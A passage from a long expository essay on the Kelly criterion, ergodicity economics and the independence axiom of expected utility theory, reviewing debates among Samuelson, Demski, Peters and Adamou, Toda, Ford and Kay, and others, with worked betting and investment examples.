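Ziemba is more critical of Tom, writing that he will eventually go bankrupt because he stakes twice the Kelly fraction. In the coin example, this is true only if money has a smallest unit or the player must stop at some minimum. Each toss raises the player's wealth by a quarter or lowers it by a fifth, with equal probability. Without such a limit, that wealth will at some point fall below any positive level, but it will also at some point rise above any level. Ziemba's warning is a good one for real gamblers, who cannot keep playing with a millionth of a cent, but it depends on a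 minimum that Samuelson's example does not include.

The most useful part of Ziemba's answer comes from the economist Harry Markowitz. If a person has a fixed utility function for final wealth, such as Tom's or Harriet's, the expected utility of Kelly betting does not approach the best she could get, even as the series of bets lengthens. If her utility instead depends on the growth rate she achieves, Kelly betting becomes the best policy in the limit. Ziemba also cites David Luenberger, who considered investors with preferences over infinite sequences of wealth. Those who do not care about any finite stretch of the sequence should consider only the mean of log growth, or its mean and variance.

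Samuelson and the defenders of Kelly agree about the coin and the theorems, but they disagree because they start from preferences over different things. A person saving for retirement will spend dollars, so it is hard to see why she should care about a growth rate except for the wealth it brings her. Luenberger's investors have even stranger preferences, since they would not mind being poor for the next thousand years. An investment fund with no closing date may be closer to such an investor, though its managers and clients still have finite lives.

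### SimonM and Demski

The same argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. In *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021), a user called SimonM objected to discussions that treated the Kelly formula as a consequence of logarithmic utility. SimonM accepted that Kelly betting maximises this utility, but thought that it is useful because bets repeat and compound. On this view, utilities and repeated bets are two ways of describing the same thing, and people pay too much attention to utility.

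Demski replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that, with one possible exception, every good argument he knew of for the Kelly formula depends at some point on logarithmic utility. Repeating the bet does not by itself justify the formula, because a risk-neutral player would still bet as aggressively as on a single bet.

He also criticises the idea of planning for a typical series. Suppose a player starts with 100 dollars and bets on 100 tosses of a fair coin. Each bet returns three times her stake on heads and nothing on tails. If she stakes half her wealth each time, she breaks even with 50 heads, ends with 400 dollars with 51, and ends with 25 dollars with 49. Each of the last two results is almost as likely as an even split, and their average is 212.50 dollars. The share of heads approaches one half as the series lengthens, but the number of heads still varies, and each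 head in place of a tail quadruples her final wealth.

Demski also doesn't think that people should generally maximise the median, since a policy can have an excellent median and a 49% chance of disaster. Maximising a lower percentile is more cautious, but it ignores everything above that percentile. He concedes that a policy that was best at every percentile would be very attractive. Among policies that stake a fixed fraction of wealth, Kelly betting approaches this as the series gets longer, but slowly. With 100 tosses of the coin from the table, a player at the tenth percentile gets 44 heads. She turns $100 into about $49 if she stakes the Kelly fraction and $81 if she stakes half of it. The Kelly fraction needs more than 2,000 tosses to do better than half of it at the tenth percentile.

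Demski allows an exception for competition. People like to be richer than those they know, which could make Kelly betting attractive without logarithmic utility. He repeats SimonM's claim that no other policy can beat Kelly more than half the time, but this claim requires the random starting capital used by Bell and Cover. Breiman's theorem about speed gives another exception. A person who wants to reach a distant target quickly has a reason to bet the Kelly fraction, although any logarithm in her utility is derived from that goal. Demski is therefore right that each argument relies on a preference, but the preference need not be logarithmic utility of money.

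A reader commenting on Demski's post suggested that derived utility might still become logarithmic if very unlikely outcomes do not dominate expected utility, as when utility has an upper limit. Breiman's work gives this some support. He proved that, for even-money bets on a coin that favours the player, the Kelly bettor's chance of reaching any given target by the last toss approaches the best possible chance as the number of tosses grows. A utility function that rises between a lower and an upper limit is equivalent to a weighted mixture of such targets, so Kelly betting comes close to the highest expected utility for anyone with such a function.

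Many other stakes do so too. Suppose a player's utility is −1/(1 + x), which lies between −1 and 0. With the earlier coin, her expected utility approaches 0 over a long series of bets whether she stakes 25% or 12.5%, because she almost surely becomes very rich in both cases. It approaches 0 faster at 12.5%, and her best stake is close to 12.5% once she has a few hundred dollars. A bounded utility function makes the choice between the two stakes matter less in absolute terms, but she still has no reason to choose the larger one.

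SimonM's best reply is about how people can learn what they want. In a passage Demski quotes, SimonM admits to having no real sense of a personal utility function, but adds, "I want my actions to be repeatable without risking ruin". Demski first thought this was an excuse but came to agree with it. Few people can say how much less a second million is worth to them than the first, but they can look at what happens when they repeat a policy, and most would be appalled by a policy of staking everything. Demski infers that their preferences are closer to logarithmic than to linear utility, and he still considers the Kelly fraction a decent rule of thumb.

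Repetition used in this way helps people discover their preferences, which may differ from person to person. Someone who studies the four stakes in the table may well prefer 12.5%, which has a slightly lower median than the Kelly fraction but a better chance of profit. If she would also choose 12.5% for other series of this bet, and isoelastic utility describes her preferences, her η is about 2.

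## Reading a utility function off the way wealth changes

The player who would rather stake 12.5% of her wealth than 25% has an η of about 2, which we have so far treated as a fact about her tastes. *Ergodicity economics*, a research programme that Peters and his colleagues began in London, tries to derive η from the way a person's wealth changes. If they are right, each kind of change has one correct utility function, and anyone who uses a different one will almost certainly end up poorer than she could have been. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters (2019) suggests that "perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are". Two investors who can buy the same fund and agree about its prospects should then put the same share of their wealth into it. This is the strongest version of the claim that attitudes to risk follow from the decision problem.

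### One player over time, many players at once

Peters calls a quantity *ergodic* if its long-run average along one path equals its average across many parallel paths. Wealth is not ergodic for players who stake everything on the coin that adds 50% or removes 40%, because the average wealth of a large crowd grows by 5% a round while each player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run.

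The economist Roger Farmer criticizes Peters in *The Peters Paradox* by pointing out that the coin itself is ergodic. The share of heads is one half both over one player's many tosses and across the crowd on any one toss. The two averages of wealth differ because the results compound. The crowd must also be enormous for its average wealth to come close to the expected value. After 100 rounds, more than half of the expected wealth belongs to players with at least 71 heads, who make up about one player in 62,000. A thousand friends who pooled their winnings would almost certainly get far less than the expected 131.5 times their money.

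With a suitable function of wealth, the average change over time again equals the average change across players. Peters and his colleagues call such a function an *ergodicity transformation*. If the player stakes a fixed 100 dollars each round, no transformation is necessary, because both averages are already 5 dollars a round. If she stakes all her wealth each round, the logarithm is a suitable function, and both averages of its change are −0.053 a round.

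*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* traces the expected change in wealth to Christiaan Huygens in the seventeenth century and the expected change in its logarithm to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the early nineteenth. Daniel Bernoulli, who used something close to Laplace's formula before him, explained the logarithm by how much people value money, while Peters and Gell-Mann explain it by how money grows.

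### From an equation for wealth to a utility function

Peters and Adamou extend this idea beyond adding and compounding. Their rule is to choose the process that will almost certainly leave the agent richer after a long enough time. Dollars gained per year can't rank compounding processes, because that figure grows without limit whether an account grows by 2% a year or by 3%. So they look for an increasing function of wealth that rises at a steady average rate. Because the function is increasing, more wealth always means a higher value, so ranking by the function gives the same order as ranking by wealth.

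Suppose that wealth x changes according to

$$dx=a(x)\,dt+b(x)\,dW.$$

Here dx is the change in wealth over a very short time dt. The drift a(x) is the average change per unit of time when wealth is x. The random shock dW has mean zero and variance dt, and the noise b(x) sets how many dollars a shock of a given size adds or removes.

Now take a function u(x) with slope u′(x) and curvature u″(x). Its change over the same short time is

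$$du=\left[a(x)\,u'(x)+\tfrac12\,b(x)^2\,u''(x)\right]dt+b(x)\,u'(x)\,dW.$$

This is Itô's lemma. The term with u″ appears because equal shocks up and down have effects on u that do not cancel when u is curved. Where the curve bends downwards, as a logarithm does, a downward shock lowers u by more than an equal upward shock raises it, so noise lowers the average rise in u.

Peters and Adamou require u to have a constant drift α and constant noise β, whatever the level of wealth. That gives two equations:

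$$a(x)\,u'(x)+\tfrac12\,b(x)^2\,u''(x)=\alpha,\qquad b(x)\,u'(x)=\beta.$$

The second equation gives the utility function directly, since

$$u'(x)=\frac{\beta}{b(x)}.$$

Where a typical shock moves many dollars, each dollar has to count for less in u. Differentiating once more gives u″ = −βb′/b², where b′ is the rate at which the noise grows with wealth. Putting both into the first equation leaves a condition on the wealth process itself:

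$$a(x)=b(x)\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+\frac{b'(x)}{2}\right).$$

If the drift and noise of wealth satisfy this condition, a utility function exists and is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Otherwise, no function of wealth has both constant drift and constant noise.

If a fund has an expected return of 4% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, then a = 0.04x and b = 0.2x. The noise is proportional to wealth, so u′ is proportional to 1/x and u is the logarithm. With β = 0.2, the condition gives α = 0.02, so the logarithm of wealth rises by an average of 0.02 a year, half the expected return.

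| Utility function | Noise b(x) | Drift a(x) | Size of shocks when wealth quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | β | α | unchanged |
| √x | 2β√x | 2α√x + β² | doubles |
| ln x | βx | (α + β²/2)x | quadruples |
| 1 − 1/x | βx² | αx² + β²x³ | grows sixteenfold |
| βeˣ | e⁻ˣ | (α/β)e⁻ˣ − e⁻²ˣ/2 | shrinks |

Cramer's square root thus suits a person whose gains and losses grow with her wealth, but less than proportionally. The first four rows belong to the isoelastic family, with η equal to 0, 1/2, 1 and 2. In general, the noise is proportional to x to the power η, so η measures how fast shocks grow as a person gets richer and is no longer a measure of her character.

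Ordinary finances can fail the condition. Peters and Adamou give a wage earner without savings as an example of additive change and someone with large investments as an example of multiplicative change, but many people have both a job and a pension fund. Suppose a woman adds a fixed salary s each year to the fund above, so that her drift is s + 0.04x while the noise is still 0.2x. Her finances fail the condition because the drift is no longer proportional to x. The logarithm of her wealth still has a long-run growth rate of 0.02, because the fund eventually becomes much larger than her pay. During her working life, however, the logarithm's expected growth rate is higher than 0.02 and depends on how much she has saved.

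### When taking risks is growth-optimal

In the last row of the table, shocks shrink as wealth grows, so a rich person tends to stay rich. The utility function curves upwards, which an economist would normally read as a taste for risk. Peters and Adamou instead read it as the best response to this kind of wealth process.

A bet that loses money on average can be worth taking if it saves time. With the paper's values of α = 0.5 and β = 1, utility rises by half a unit per unit of time on average. Suppose someone with a wealth of 2 can bet on a fair coin that costs her 1 on tails and pays 0.5 on heads. If she loses, she needs about 9.3 units of time on average to get from 1 back to 2. If she wins, she saves the roughly 9.6 units it would have taken on average to get from 2 to 2.5. The bet therefore saves her time on average, so she should accept it.

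The example leaves out some losers, however. The function eˣ is always above zero, but a quantity with constant drift and constant noise can fall below it. For someone who starts with a wealth of 1, the chance that this quantity eventually reaches zero is about 6.6%, and as it does, her wealth falls without limit. Peters and Adamou work out the distribution of wealth using only the paths on which this never happens. Risk-seeking may be the best policy for everyone on those paths, but nobody knows beforehand whether she is on one.

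Utility functions with η above 1 have the opposite problem. The function 1 − 1/x can never exceed 1, so it cannot keep rising at a constant rate. If it starts at 0 and rises by an average of 0.05 a year, it reaches 1 after 20 years on average, and wealth is then infinite. Peters and Adamou mention this ceiling only as a limit on where their formulas apply, but it also means that no wealth process that runs forever can make an η above 1 growth-optimal while utility keeps growing. The median investor in Paravisini and Rappoport's study had an η of 1.62, and the player who stakes 12.5% has one of about 2. On this theory, both are either making a mistake or expecting odds worse than the real ones.

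### Why should anyone maximise growth?

A wealth process determines a utility function only for someone who already wants the highest long-run growth. The economist Akhil Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, asks why everyone should want that. Professional gamblers may, but people at a friendly poker game often do not. Peters's stated reason is that he himself would optimise growth, and Rao objects to treating one man's introspection as universal. Rao would accept the conditional claim that if people maximise a growth rate, they should choose according to the utility function derived from it.

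The first of Peters and Adamou's two further arguments is that nobody ever receives an expected utility. A person lives through one path, so an average over paths she will never see should not concern her. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory does not assume she will receive the average. It uses the average to rank gambles before the result is known, and the usual proofs of the theory involve neither parallel worlds nor long runs. They are right about this. The tenant who refused two tosses was weighing a one-in-four risk of eviction, not hoping to collect 85.25 dollars.

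Peters (2020) answered in *Reply to: Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, and he and Adamou still defend the argument in 2026. They also claim that people who maximise expected utility are certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. This is true of a player with linear utility who stakes everything on the coin, but not of the player with η = 2, who stakes 12.5% and whose wealth typically grows by 0.47% a round. Her utility almost surely rises in the long run, though more slowly than at the Kelly fraction.

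The other argument is the evolutionary one that those who maximise growth will eventually own nearly everything. A commenter on *Meetup notes Ole Peters on ergodicity*, a LessWrong post about the theory, finds this the most convincing part and adds that it is perfectly compatible with expected utility. Selection could explain why many surviving investors behave as if their utility were logarithmic. But it gives an individual no reason to want what the survivors want, and a preference produced by selection is still a preference. Such a preference would also reflect the conditions under which it was selected, which may differ from those the individual faces now.

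Doctor and colleagues also use an example to criticize the goal itself. A person has 10,000 dollars and must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Under process A, her wealth is certain to shrink to a thousandth of its size each round, leaving her with a thousandth of a cent. Under process B, her wealth grows tenfold each round with probability 0.9999 and is otherwise multiplied by 10 to the power −200,000. B gives her ten million dollars with a probability above 99.9%. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because her wealth falls by three powers of ten a round under A and by an average of about 19 under B.

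Anyone would choose B. A defender of growth optimality can reply that the criterion is about long series, and over a long series it does rank the two correctly. After about 7,000 rounds, a player who chose B has probably suffered the disaster and fallen behind one who chose A, though by then both have almost nothing left. The example is extreme, but its point is fair, because people who face only three rounds should choose based on what is likely to happen in those rounds.

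Doctor and colleagues also make a more ordinary objection, that a single growth rate doesn't show when the money comes. Timing matters because people spend money throughout their lives, and they want to avoid bad years and have more while raising children.

### How does a single bet repeat?

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* replaces the utility function with a description of how a bet repeats. Peters and Gell-Mann hold that this description depends on the actual situation and not on what people choose. They also reject the idea of a one-off bet, because every bet affects what a person can do afterwards. For example, someone who loses her house cannot bet it again. A gamble is truly isolated only if the player dies right after the toss, and they say that their methods are not meant for that case.

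Bets have consequences, but the choices that follow a bet are rarely the same bet again. Once the tenant has tossed her coin, her rent is due. Backward induction can account for her actual later choices, whereas a growth rate replaces them with an endless series of the same toss.

Her answer can depend on how she imagines that series. Suppose she has 100 dollars and a single offer to stake it all on the coin. If she imagines staking 100 dollars every round, her wealth grows by an average of 5 dollars a round, so she should accept. If she imagines staking everything every round, her wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, so she should refuse. If she has more than 200 dollars, staking the same share of her wealth each round also gives positive growth, so she should accept either way. The choice of series therefore hardly matters when the stake is small relative to her wealth.

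Another comment on the meetup notes describes a case where growth optimality and logarithmic utility give different answers. A player with 30 dollars can toss a fair coin to win 15 dollars or lose 11, and the amounts stay the same in later rounds. Under growth optimality she should accept, since she gains 2 dollars a round on average. With logarithmic utility she should refuse, because 45 × 19 is less than 30². Linear utility is growth-optimal here only if she can borrow, in which case accepting makes her rich in the long run. If she must stop when her money runs out, three losses at the start would bankrupt her, and her chance of eventually going broke is more than one in three.

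Rao asks how the theory can treat one toss of the original coin differently from a package of two tosses with no chance to stop. Repeated forever, both produce the same path, so a growth-optimal player who stakes everything refuses both. But the tenant had good reason to accept one toss and refuse the package. Rao also suspects that the theory could lead to circular preferences. It can't if the same way of repeating applies to all the options, because each option then has a single number, and ranking options by a single number can't produce a cycle.

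In the comments on *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, Demski objects that it seems "a bit ad-hoc to rummage around" for an ergodic quantity and then maximise it. There might be several such quantities, or none, and a single decision could belong to many different infinite series. He doubts these objections are decisive, and he admires Peters for working out a decision theory for frequentists, who define an event's probability as the share of cases in a long series in which it occurs. But frequentists have always had to say which series a single case belongs to, and he thinks Peters has the same problem.

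The example of the woman with a salary and a fund shows that there may be no function of the kind Peters and Adamou require. There can also be several, if we require only that the function's average change across parallel paths equal its average change over time on a single path. For the fund with a 4% return and a 20% standard deviation, both averages are exactly 0.02 a year for ln x, and also for the blend ln x − 1/x. Yet the two functions lead to different portfolios. If cash pays no interest, someone with logarithmic utility should keep everything in the fund, while someone with the blended utility and a wealth of 1 should keep two-thirds in the fund and a third in cash.

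Peters and Adamou avoid this ambiguity by also requiring constant noise, which rules out the blend but not the logarithm. They could also point out that the logarithm works for any share of wealth in the fund, while the blend works only for this one. A better defence is that their ranking never depended on the function, because it is based on who is richer in the end, and every increasing function gives the same answer to that. Demski's charge therefore has less force against the choice of function than against the choice of series, which neither the coin nor the mathematics determines.

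### How long is the long run?

Taken literally, the rule can lead to absurd choices. A person who follows it chooses whatever is almost certain to make her richer after a long enough time. She should therefore choose one dollar in an account that grows by 1% a year over saving a million dollars in cash every year. The account will eventually exceed the cash savings, but this takes about 2,160 years.

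Investment decisions raise the same difficulty in a milder form. *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares the theory with Merton's formula for the share of wealth to put in a risky asset. Growth optimality gives everyone the share that Merton's formula gives for η = 1. If stocks beat the safe asset by four percentage points with a standard deviation of 20%, as in the earlier example, growth optimality implies that everyone should hold only stocks, while under Merton's formula an investor with η = 2 would put in only half of her wealth.

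Toda also shows that the average growth rate over T years has a standard deviation of σθ/√T, where θ is the share of wealth in stocks and σ is the standard deviation of their yearly return. This shrinks to zero as T grows, but slowly. The fully invested person's typical growth rate is half a percentage point higher than the half-invested person's, but after 40 years she has only a 62% chance of being ahead. She would need about 1,080 years for that chance to reach 95%. An investor saving for one retirement is therefore far from the near-certainty that is supposed to make growth the obvious goal.

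The result also depends on whether the number of players or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. When players stake everything on the coin, their average wealth grows if the number of players goes to infinity while the number of rounds stays fixed, but shrinks if the rounds go to infinity while the number of players stays fixed. A single player who will toss a hundred times is in neither situation. *A non logarithmic argument for Kelly*, a reply to Demski on the Alignment Forum, uses time averages to argue for Kelly betting and notes that switching the order of its two limits would recommend staking everything instead.

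### What would count against the theory?

Peters complains that economists can explain any choice by picking a suitable utility function. His own theory leaves less freedom when the wealth process is known. If an investor holds half the growth-optimal share of stocks, expected utility theory can explain her choice by setting η = 2, but the choice contradicts growth optimality.

The freedom to choose a utility function returns if nobody knows how a person believes her wealth changes. Peters and Adamou prove that every utility function with a sufficiently smooth inverse is growth-optimal for some wealth process. They suggest that the process a person thinks she is in can be inferred from her choices. An investor who holds too little stock may then expect lower returns or larger swings than the data show. Unless someone measures her beliefs separately, her caution can be explained equally well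 by those beliefs or by a dislike of risk. Against this view, Doctor and colleagues point to a study of 2,939 people in 30 countries that found clear differences in attitudes to risk between individuals. Those differences are evidence against Peters only to the extent that the people faced the same circumstances and knew it.

Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because it has produced few testable predictions, though he allows that the portfolio formula is one. He describes an investor who lives for three periods, earns an income in each, and decides how much to spend and how much to put in stocks. Any good doctoral student could solve this problem with standard methods, but Toda could not find out what growth optimality recommends for this investor. The 2026 version of Peters and Adamou's paper still does not model spending, so his challenge remains unanswered.

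The broader accusation of pseudoscience is wrong, because the theory makes a prediction that an experiment could refute. Peters and Adamou predict that a person's apparent utility function will change when the experimenter changes how wealth evolves, so a finding that it stayed the same would count against them. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, report strong evidence that it changes. Whether it changes for the reasons Peters gives is a harder question.

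### Three rounds in *Econ Journal Watch*

Ford and Kay's *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) began the longest published exchange about the theory. They argue that ergodicity economics is the old idea of maximising growth with a new metaphysical justification. They hold that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, which limits their use. They also argue that Peters needs psychology, because any general theory of choice under uncertainty does, and that his criticisms of utility theory rest on a misunderstanding.

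In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) take Ford and Kay to be saying that the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and so gives trivial results identical to a form of expected utility theory. They answer that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that the model makes different predictions, which experiments have supported.

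On uncertainty, each side is right about a different quantity. If a player stakes the Kelly fraction on the coin, her wealth could easily be three times higher or lower than its typical value after 100 rounds, and 70,000 times higher or lower after 10,000. Hulme and colleagues are right that this is a great deal of uncertainty. Between round 100 and round 10,000, however, the standard deviation of her average growth rate falls from about 1.1 percentage points a round to 0.11. Growth optimality ranks options by the limit of that rate, which has no uncertainty. Peters and Adamou write that randomness vanishes from the system in this limit, which is true of the growth rate but badly wrong about wealth.

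Hulme and colleagues make the stronger argument about predictions. Growth optimality and logarithmic utility imply the same stake when gains compound, but different choices on the bet that wins 15 dollars or loses 11. No single utility function of wealth gives the growth-optimal answer in both settings. It is a separate question whether someone who switches between utility functions violates the independence axiom.

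In the third round, Ford and Kay reply in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024) that Hulme and colleagues misread them on both alleged mistakes, and conclude that their own criticism remains unanswered. Ford has since made the main point more simply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he says that anyone who uses the theory to decide what to do needs a positive reason for it, and doubts that one exists. Showing that wealth remains uncertain or that laboratory subjects change their behaviour does not supply that reason. Two years later, Peters and Adamou still begin by supposing that the agent wants to be richer in the long run. In *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, the economist Jason Collins, who set out to give the idea a fair hearing, writes that Ford and Kay, like Doctor and colleagues, deal well with its claims about economics.

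### Growth optimality as a set of axioms

Peters and Adamou present their conditions on wealth processes as an alternative to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which they regard as psychological. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, asks instead what preferences someone must have if she maximises growth. He is sympathetic to the theory and wants to give its critics something definite to criticise.

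His agent ranks whole wealth processes, and Lawson places five conditions on the ranking:

1. *Consistency*: she can compare any two processes, and her comparisons never run in a circle.
2. *The Archimedean axiom*: if she ranks three processes, some mixture of the best and worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse.
3. *Independence*: if she prefers one process to another, she still does after mixing each with the same third process.
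4. *Monotonicity*: she prefers a process that always gives her at least as much wealth.
5. *Ergodicity*: she prefers one process to another exactly when some function f of her wealth grows faster under it in the long run.

Lawson concludes that such an agent ranks processes by the expected value of f, and that this expected value equals the long-run growth rate. The first four conditions alone would allow her almost any increasing utility function, and the fifth removes that freedom by assuming that she prefers growth. This is an assumption about her preferences, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are, and it requires much more than consistency.

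Lawson also mixes wealth, as when someone splits her money between two accounts, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern mix gambles by giving each a probability, as when a coin toss decides which gamble a person faces. Mixing wealth causes a problem when wealth compounds. Suppose three accounts grow by 10%, 5% and 3% a year. The Archimedean axiom implies that some split between the 10% and 3% accounts is worse than the 5% account. But if even one cent of every dollar goes into the 10% account, the split overtakes the 5% account within a century and then grows by nearly 10% a year. The ergodicity axiom thus implies that every such split is better. The two axioms cannot both hold for these accounts, so the list of axioms needs repair before it can serve as a foundation for the compounding case.

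Lawson concedes that "life is pre-asymptotic". Between two processes with the same growth rate, he suggests, an agent might prefer the one that settles down to it sooner. He also sees a way to bring personal differences back in. If the wealth process makes an isoelastic function with coefficient γ growth-optimal, a given person could have the utility function

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\lambda\gamma}}{1-\lambda\gamma},$$

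where λ is her own degree of caution. How her wealth changes would then set γ, and her tastes would set λ. When gains compound, γ is 1, so the player who stakes 25% on the coin has a λ of 1 and the one who stakes 12.5% has a λ of about 2.

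## Changed utility or changed policy: the independence axiom

A growth-optimal player treats money as linear when her gains add and as logarithmic when they compound, so her utility function seems to change with her circumstances. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post, argues that such a player violates the independence axiom and is no worse off for doing so. But a person can rank gambles differently in new circumstances because the same goal now requires a different policy, and doing so does not violate the axiom.

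### What the axiom requires

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* gives Samuelson's version of the axiom. For every lottery Q and every positive probability p, lottery A is at least as good as lottery B if and only if getting A with probability p and Q otherwise is at least as good as getting B with probability p and Q otherwise. To see its appeal, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent gets Q. If the coin lands tails, she gets Q whatever she chose, so her choice matters only if it lands heads, when it is a choice between A and B.

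The axiom lets a theorist measure a utility in one gamble and use it in another. The traveller who gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75 was indifferent between Bangkok and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. If she is offered an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, the axiom lets her replace Bangkok with the lottery she finds equally good, which leaves a three-in-eight chance of Cardiff. The gamble is therefore worth 0.375, half of Bangkok's 0.75. Because the utility of every gamble must be the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, the theorist can change only the zero point and the unit. Squaring the utilities would keep the three cities in order but lower Bangkok to 0.5625, while the lottery she finds equally good would still be worth 0.75.

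Someone who violates the independence axiom but satisfies the others can still assign a number to every gamble. Etchart (2002) explains that these numbers cannot be expected utilities.

Maurice Allais produced the best-known violation in 1953. He asked people to choose between options 1 and 2, and then between options 3 and 4.

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
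|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | 0 | 11% | 89% |

An urn holds 11 red balls and 89 white ones, and one ball is drawn. A red ball pays a million under options 1 and 4, and gives ten chances in eleven of five million under options 2 and 3. A white ball pays a million under options 1 and 2, and nothing under options 3 and 4. Most people choose 1 over 2 and 3 over 4. Changing what a white ball pays therefore reverses their choice between the sure million and the gamble on red, even though a white ball pays the same under both options in each choice.

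### Preparing for a prize

A person can seem to violate the independence axiom when an observer leaves out something she must do before she learns the outcome. Suppose a ministry will send a diplomat to Tokyo or Moscow. She has time to learn only one language and must begin before the ministry decides. Either posting is worth 1 to her if she speaks the local language and 0 if she does not.

| Prospect | Value if she learns Japanese | Value if she learns Russian | Best she can do |
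|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moscow for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even chance of either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

She is indifferent between Tokyo and Moscow, so the axiom seems to require that she find an even chance of either just as good, but she finds it half as good. She can also appear to reverse her preference. If Moscow with Russian were worth only 0.9, she would prefer Tokyo to Moscow. But if each were mixed with an even chance of Moscow, she would prefer the first mixture, Moscow for certain, worth 0.9, to the second, an even chance of Tokyo or Moscow, worth 0.5.

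She has maximised expected utility throughout. If pᵢ is the probability of posting i and a is the language she learns, then the value of the lottery p is

$$V(p)=\max_a\sum_i p_i\,u(a,i).$$

For any one language, this is an ordinary expected utility and obeys the axiom. The axiom appears to fail because the best language to study depends on the lottery. It holds again if we rank plans by their full outcomes, such as "Tokyo with Japanese" or "Moscow with Japanese". An even chance of Tokyo with Japanese or Moscow with Russian is worth 1, as the axiom requires. But she can get that lottery only if the ministry tells her the posting before she starts to study.

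Economists call her ranking of the postings an *induced preference*. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, and Mark Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, analysed such preferences, which arise whenever people have to act before a risk resolves. In economics, acting usually means deciding how much to spend, a case Spence and Zeckhauser (1972) had already studied in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*. For example, a worker with logarithmic utility earns 40,000 dollars this year, has an even chance of earning 40,000 or 80,000 next year, and can borrow and save without interest. If she learns her future pay now, she can spend the same amount in both years. If she has to wait, she does best to spend about 46,300 this year, which is too much if her pay stays at 40,000 and too little if it doubles.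 Learning now is worth about 2% of her spending in both years, even though it doesn't change her pay or its odds.

Planning can even produce Allais's pattern. Suppose someone must decide today whether to sign a contract for a house, before she learns whether she has won.

| Prize | Utility if she signs | Utility if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1.2 | 1 |
| $1 million | 1 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | −30 | 0 |

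With option 1, she signs and gets 1. With option 2, she does not sign, because there is a 1% risk that she would owe money she does not have, and the option is worth 0.812. She does not sign with option 3 or option 4 either, and they are worth 0.10 and 0.088. So she chooses option 1 over option 2 and option 3 over option 4. If she could learn the result before signing, option 2 would be worth 1.01 and she would choose it over option 1. Planning cannot explain every violation of independence, because experimenters have also found violations when people learn the result at once.

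The formula for V also implies that a mixture of two lotteries can never be worth more than the better of the two, because a single plan has to serve for both. In a commonly discussed example, a parent has one car to give and would rather toss a coin between two children than choose either of them. A hidden need to prepare cannot explain this strict preference for the coin.

People may also care when they learn a result even if they can do nothing with the news. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish this "psychic" preference from the planning value of early information. Kreps and Porteus modeled it in 1978, and Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, applies their model to people who like to keep hoping and so prefer to find out late. She shows that the model keeps independence among lotteries that resolve at the same date, but it drops the rule that two lotteries are equivalent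 whenever they give the same final outcomes the same probabilities.

### The argument on LessWrong

In *On The Independence Axiom*, the growth-optimal player's utility function depends on the whole wealth process, so a common component that changes the process can also change the function, and with it the player's choice between the parts that differ. A commenter replies that the player has one fixed goal, to maximize the expected logarithm of final wealth. On this view, a different process calls for a different policy, and someone with ordinary logarithmic utility would make all the same choices.

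This kind of reply is right about the diplomat and the tenant, who each keep one utility function and change only their plans. But growth optimality is not logarithmic utility, as the post's author points out. The two give different answers, for instance, on the repeated toss that wins 15 dollars or loses 11. The commenter answers that they converge as wealth grows and each bet becomes small relative to it. That is true for players whose wealth grows enough, but the two rules still differ on the first toss.

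So the growth-optimal player does not have a fixed logarithmic utility. The author argues that a common component can reverse her choices, and gives an example in which she chooses between two packages. Both contain a 90% chance of the common component, C. The remaining 10% brings a gamble that doubles or halves her wealth with equal probability in one package, and a safe gain of 5,000 dollars in the other. The author thinks that she can take the gamble if C is a million dollars, because she then has a safety net, but should choose the safe gain if C is nothing.

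This is wrong, as a reader of the post saw, because she gets the million only when she does *not* face the gamble. Whatever C is, she runs the same 5% risk of losing half her wealth. A payment that came *alongside* the gamble could change her decision. Someone with logarithmic utility and 30 dollars refuses the toss that wins 15 or loses 11, but accepts it if she also receives 60 dollars for certain, because 105 × 79 is more than 90². This does not violate the axiom, since the payment changes the final outcomes of the gamble. The axiom concerns a component that she gets instead of the gamble, whereas a salary or a second investment usually comes on top of it.

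The author could apply a single function to the whole package. Suppose a coin decides whether she gets the toss or C. If C is a compounding investment, she uses the logarithm throughout and refuses the toss, but if C is a wage, she uses the linear function and accepts it. This rule violates independence, but a wish for growth gives her no reason to follow it, because if she gets the toss, the investment she missed has no effect on how her wealth will grow.

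### Growth as a criterion

Growth optimality does conflict with the axiom in another way. Suppose accounts A, B and C grow by 3%, 2% and 10% a year. Peters and Adamou's rule ranks A above B because A almost surely leaves her richer after a long enough time. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether she gets the account she chose or C. Under the axiom, she should still prefer to choose A. On heads, A leaves her richer than B would have, but on tails she gets C whichever she chose. Choosing A therefore leaves her richer with probability only one half, however long she waits, so the rule does not rank the two choices.

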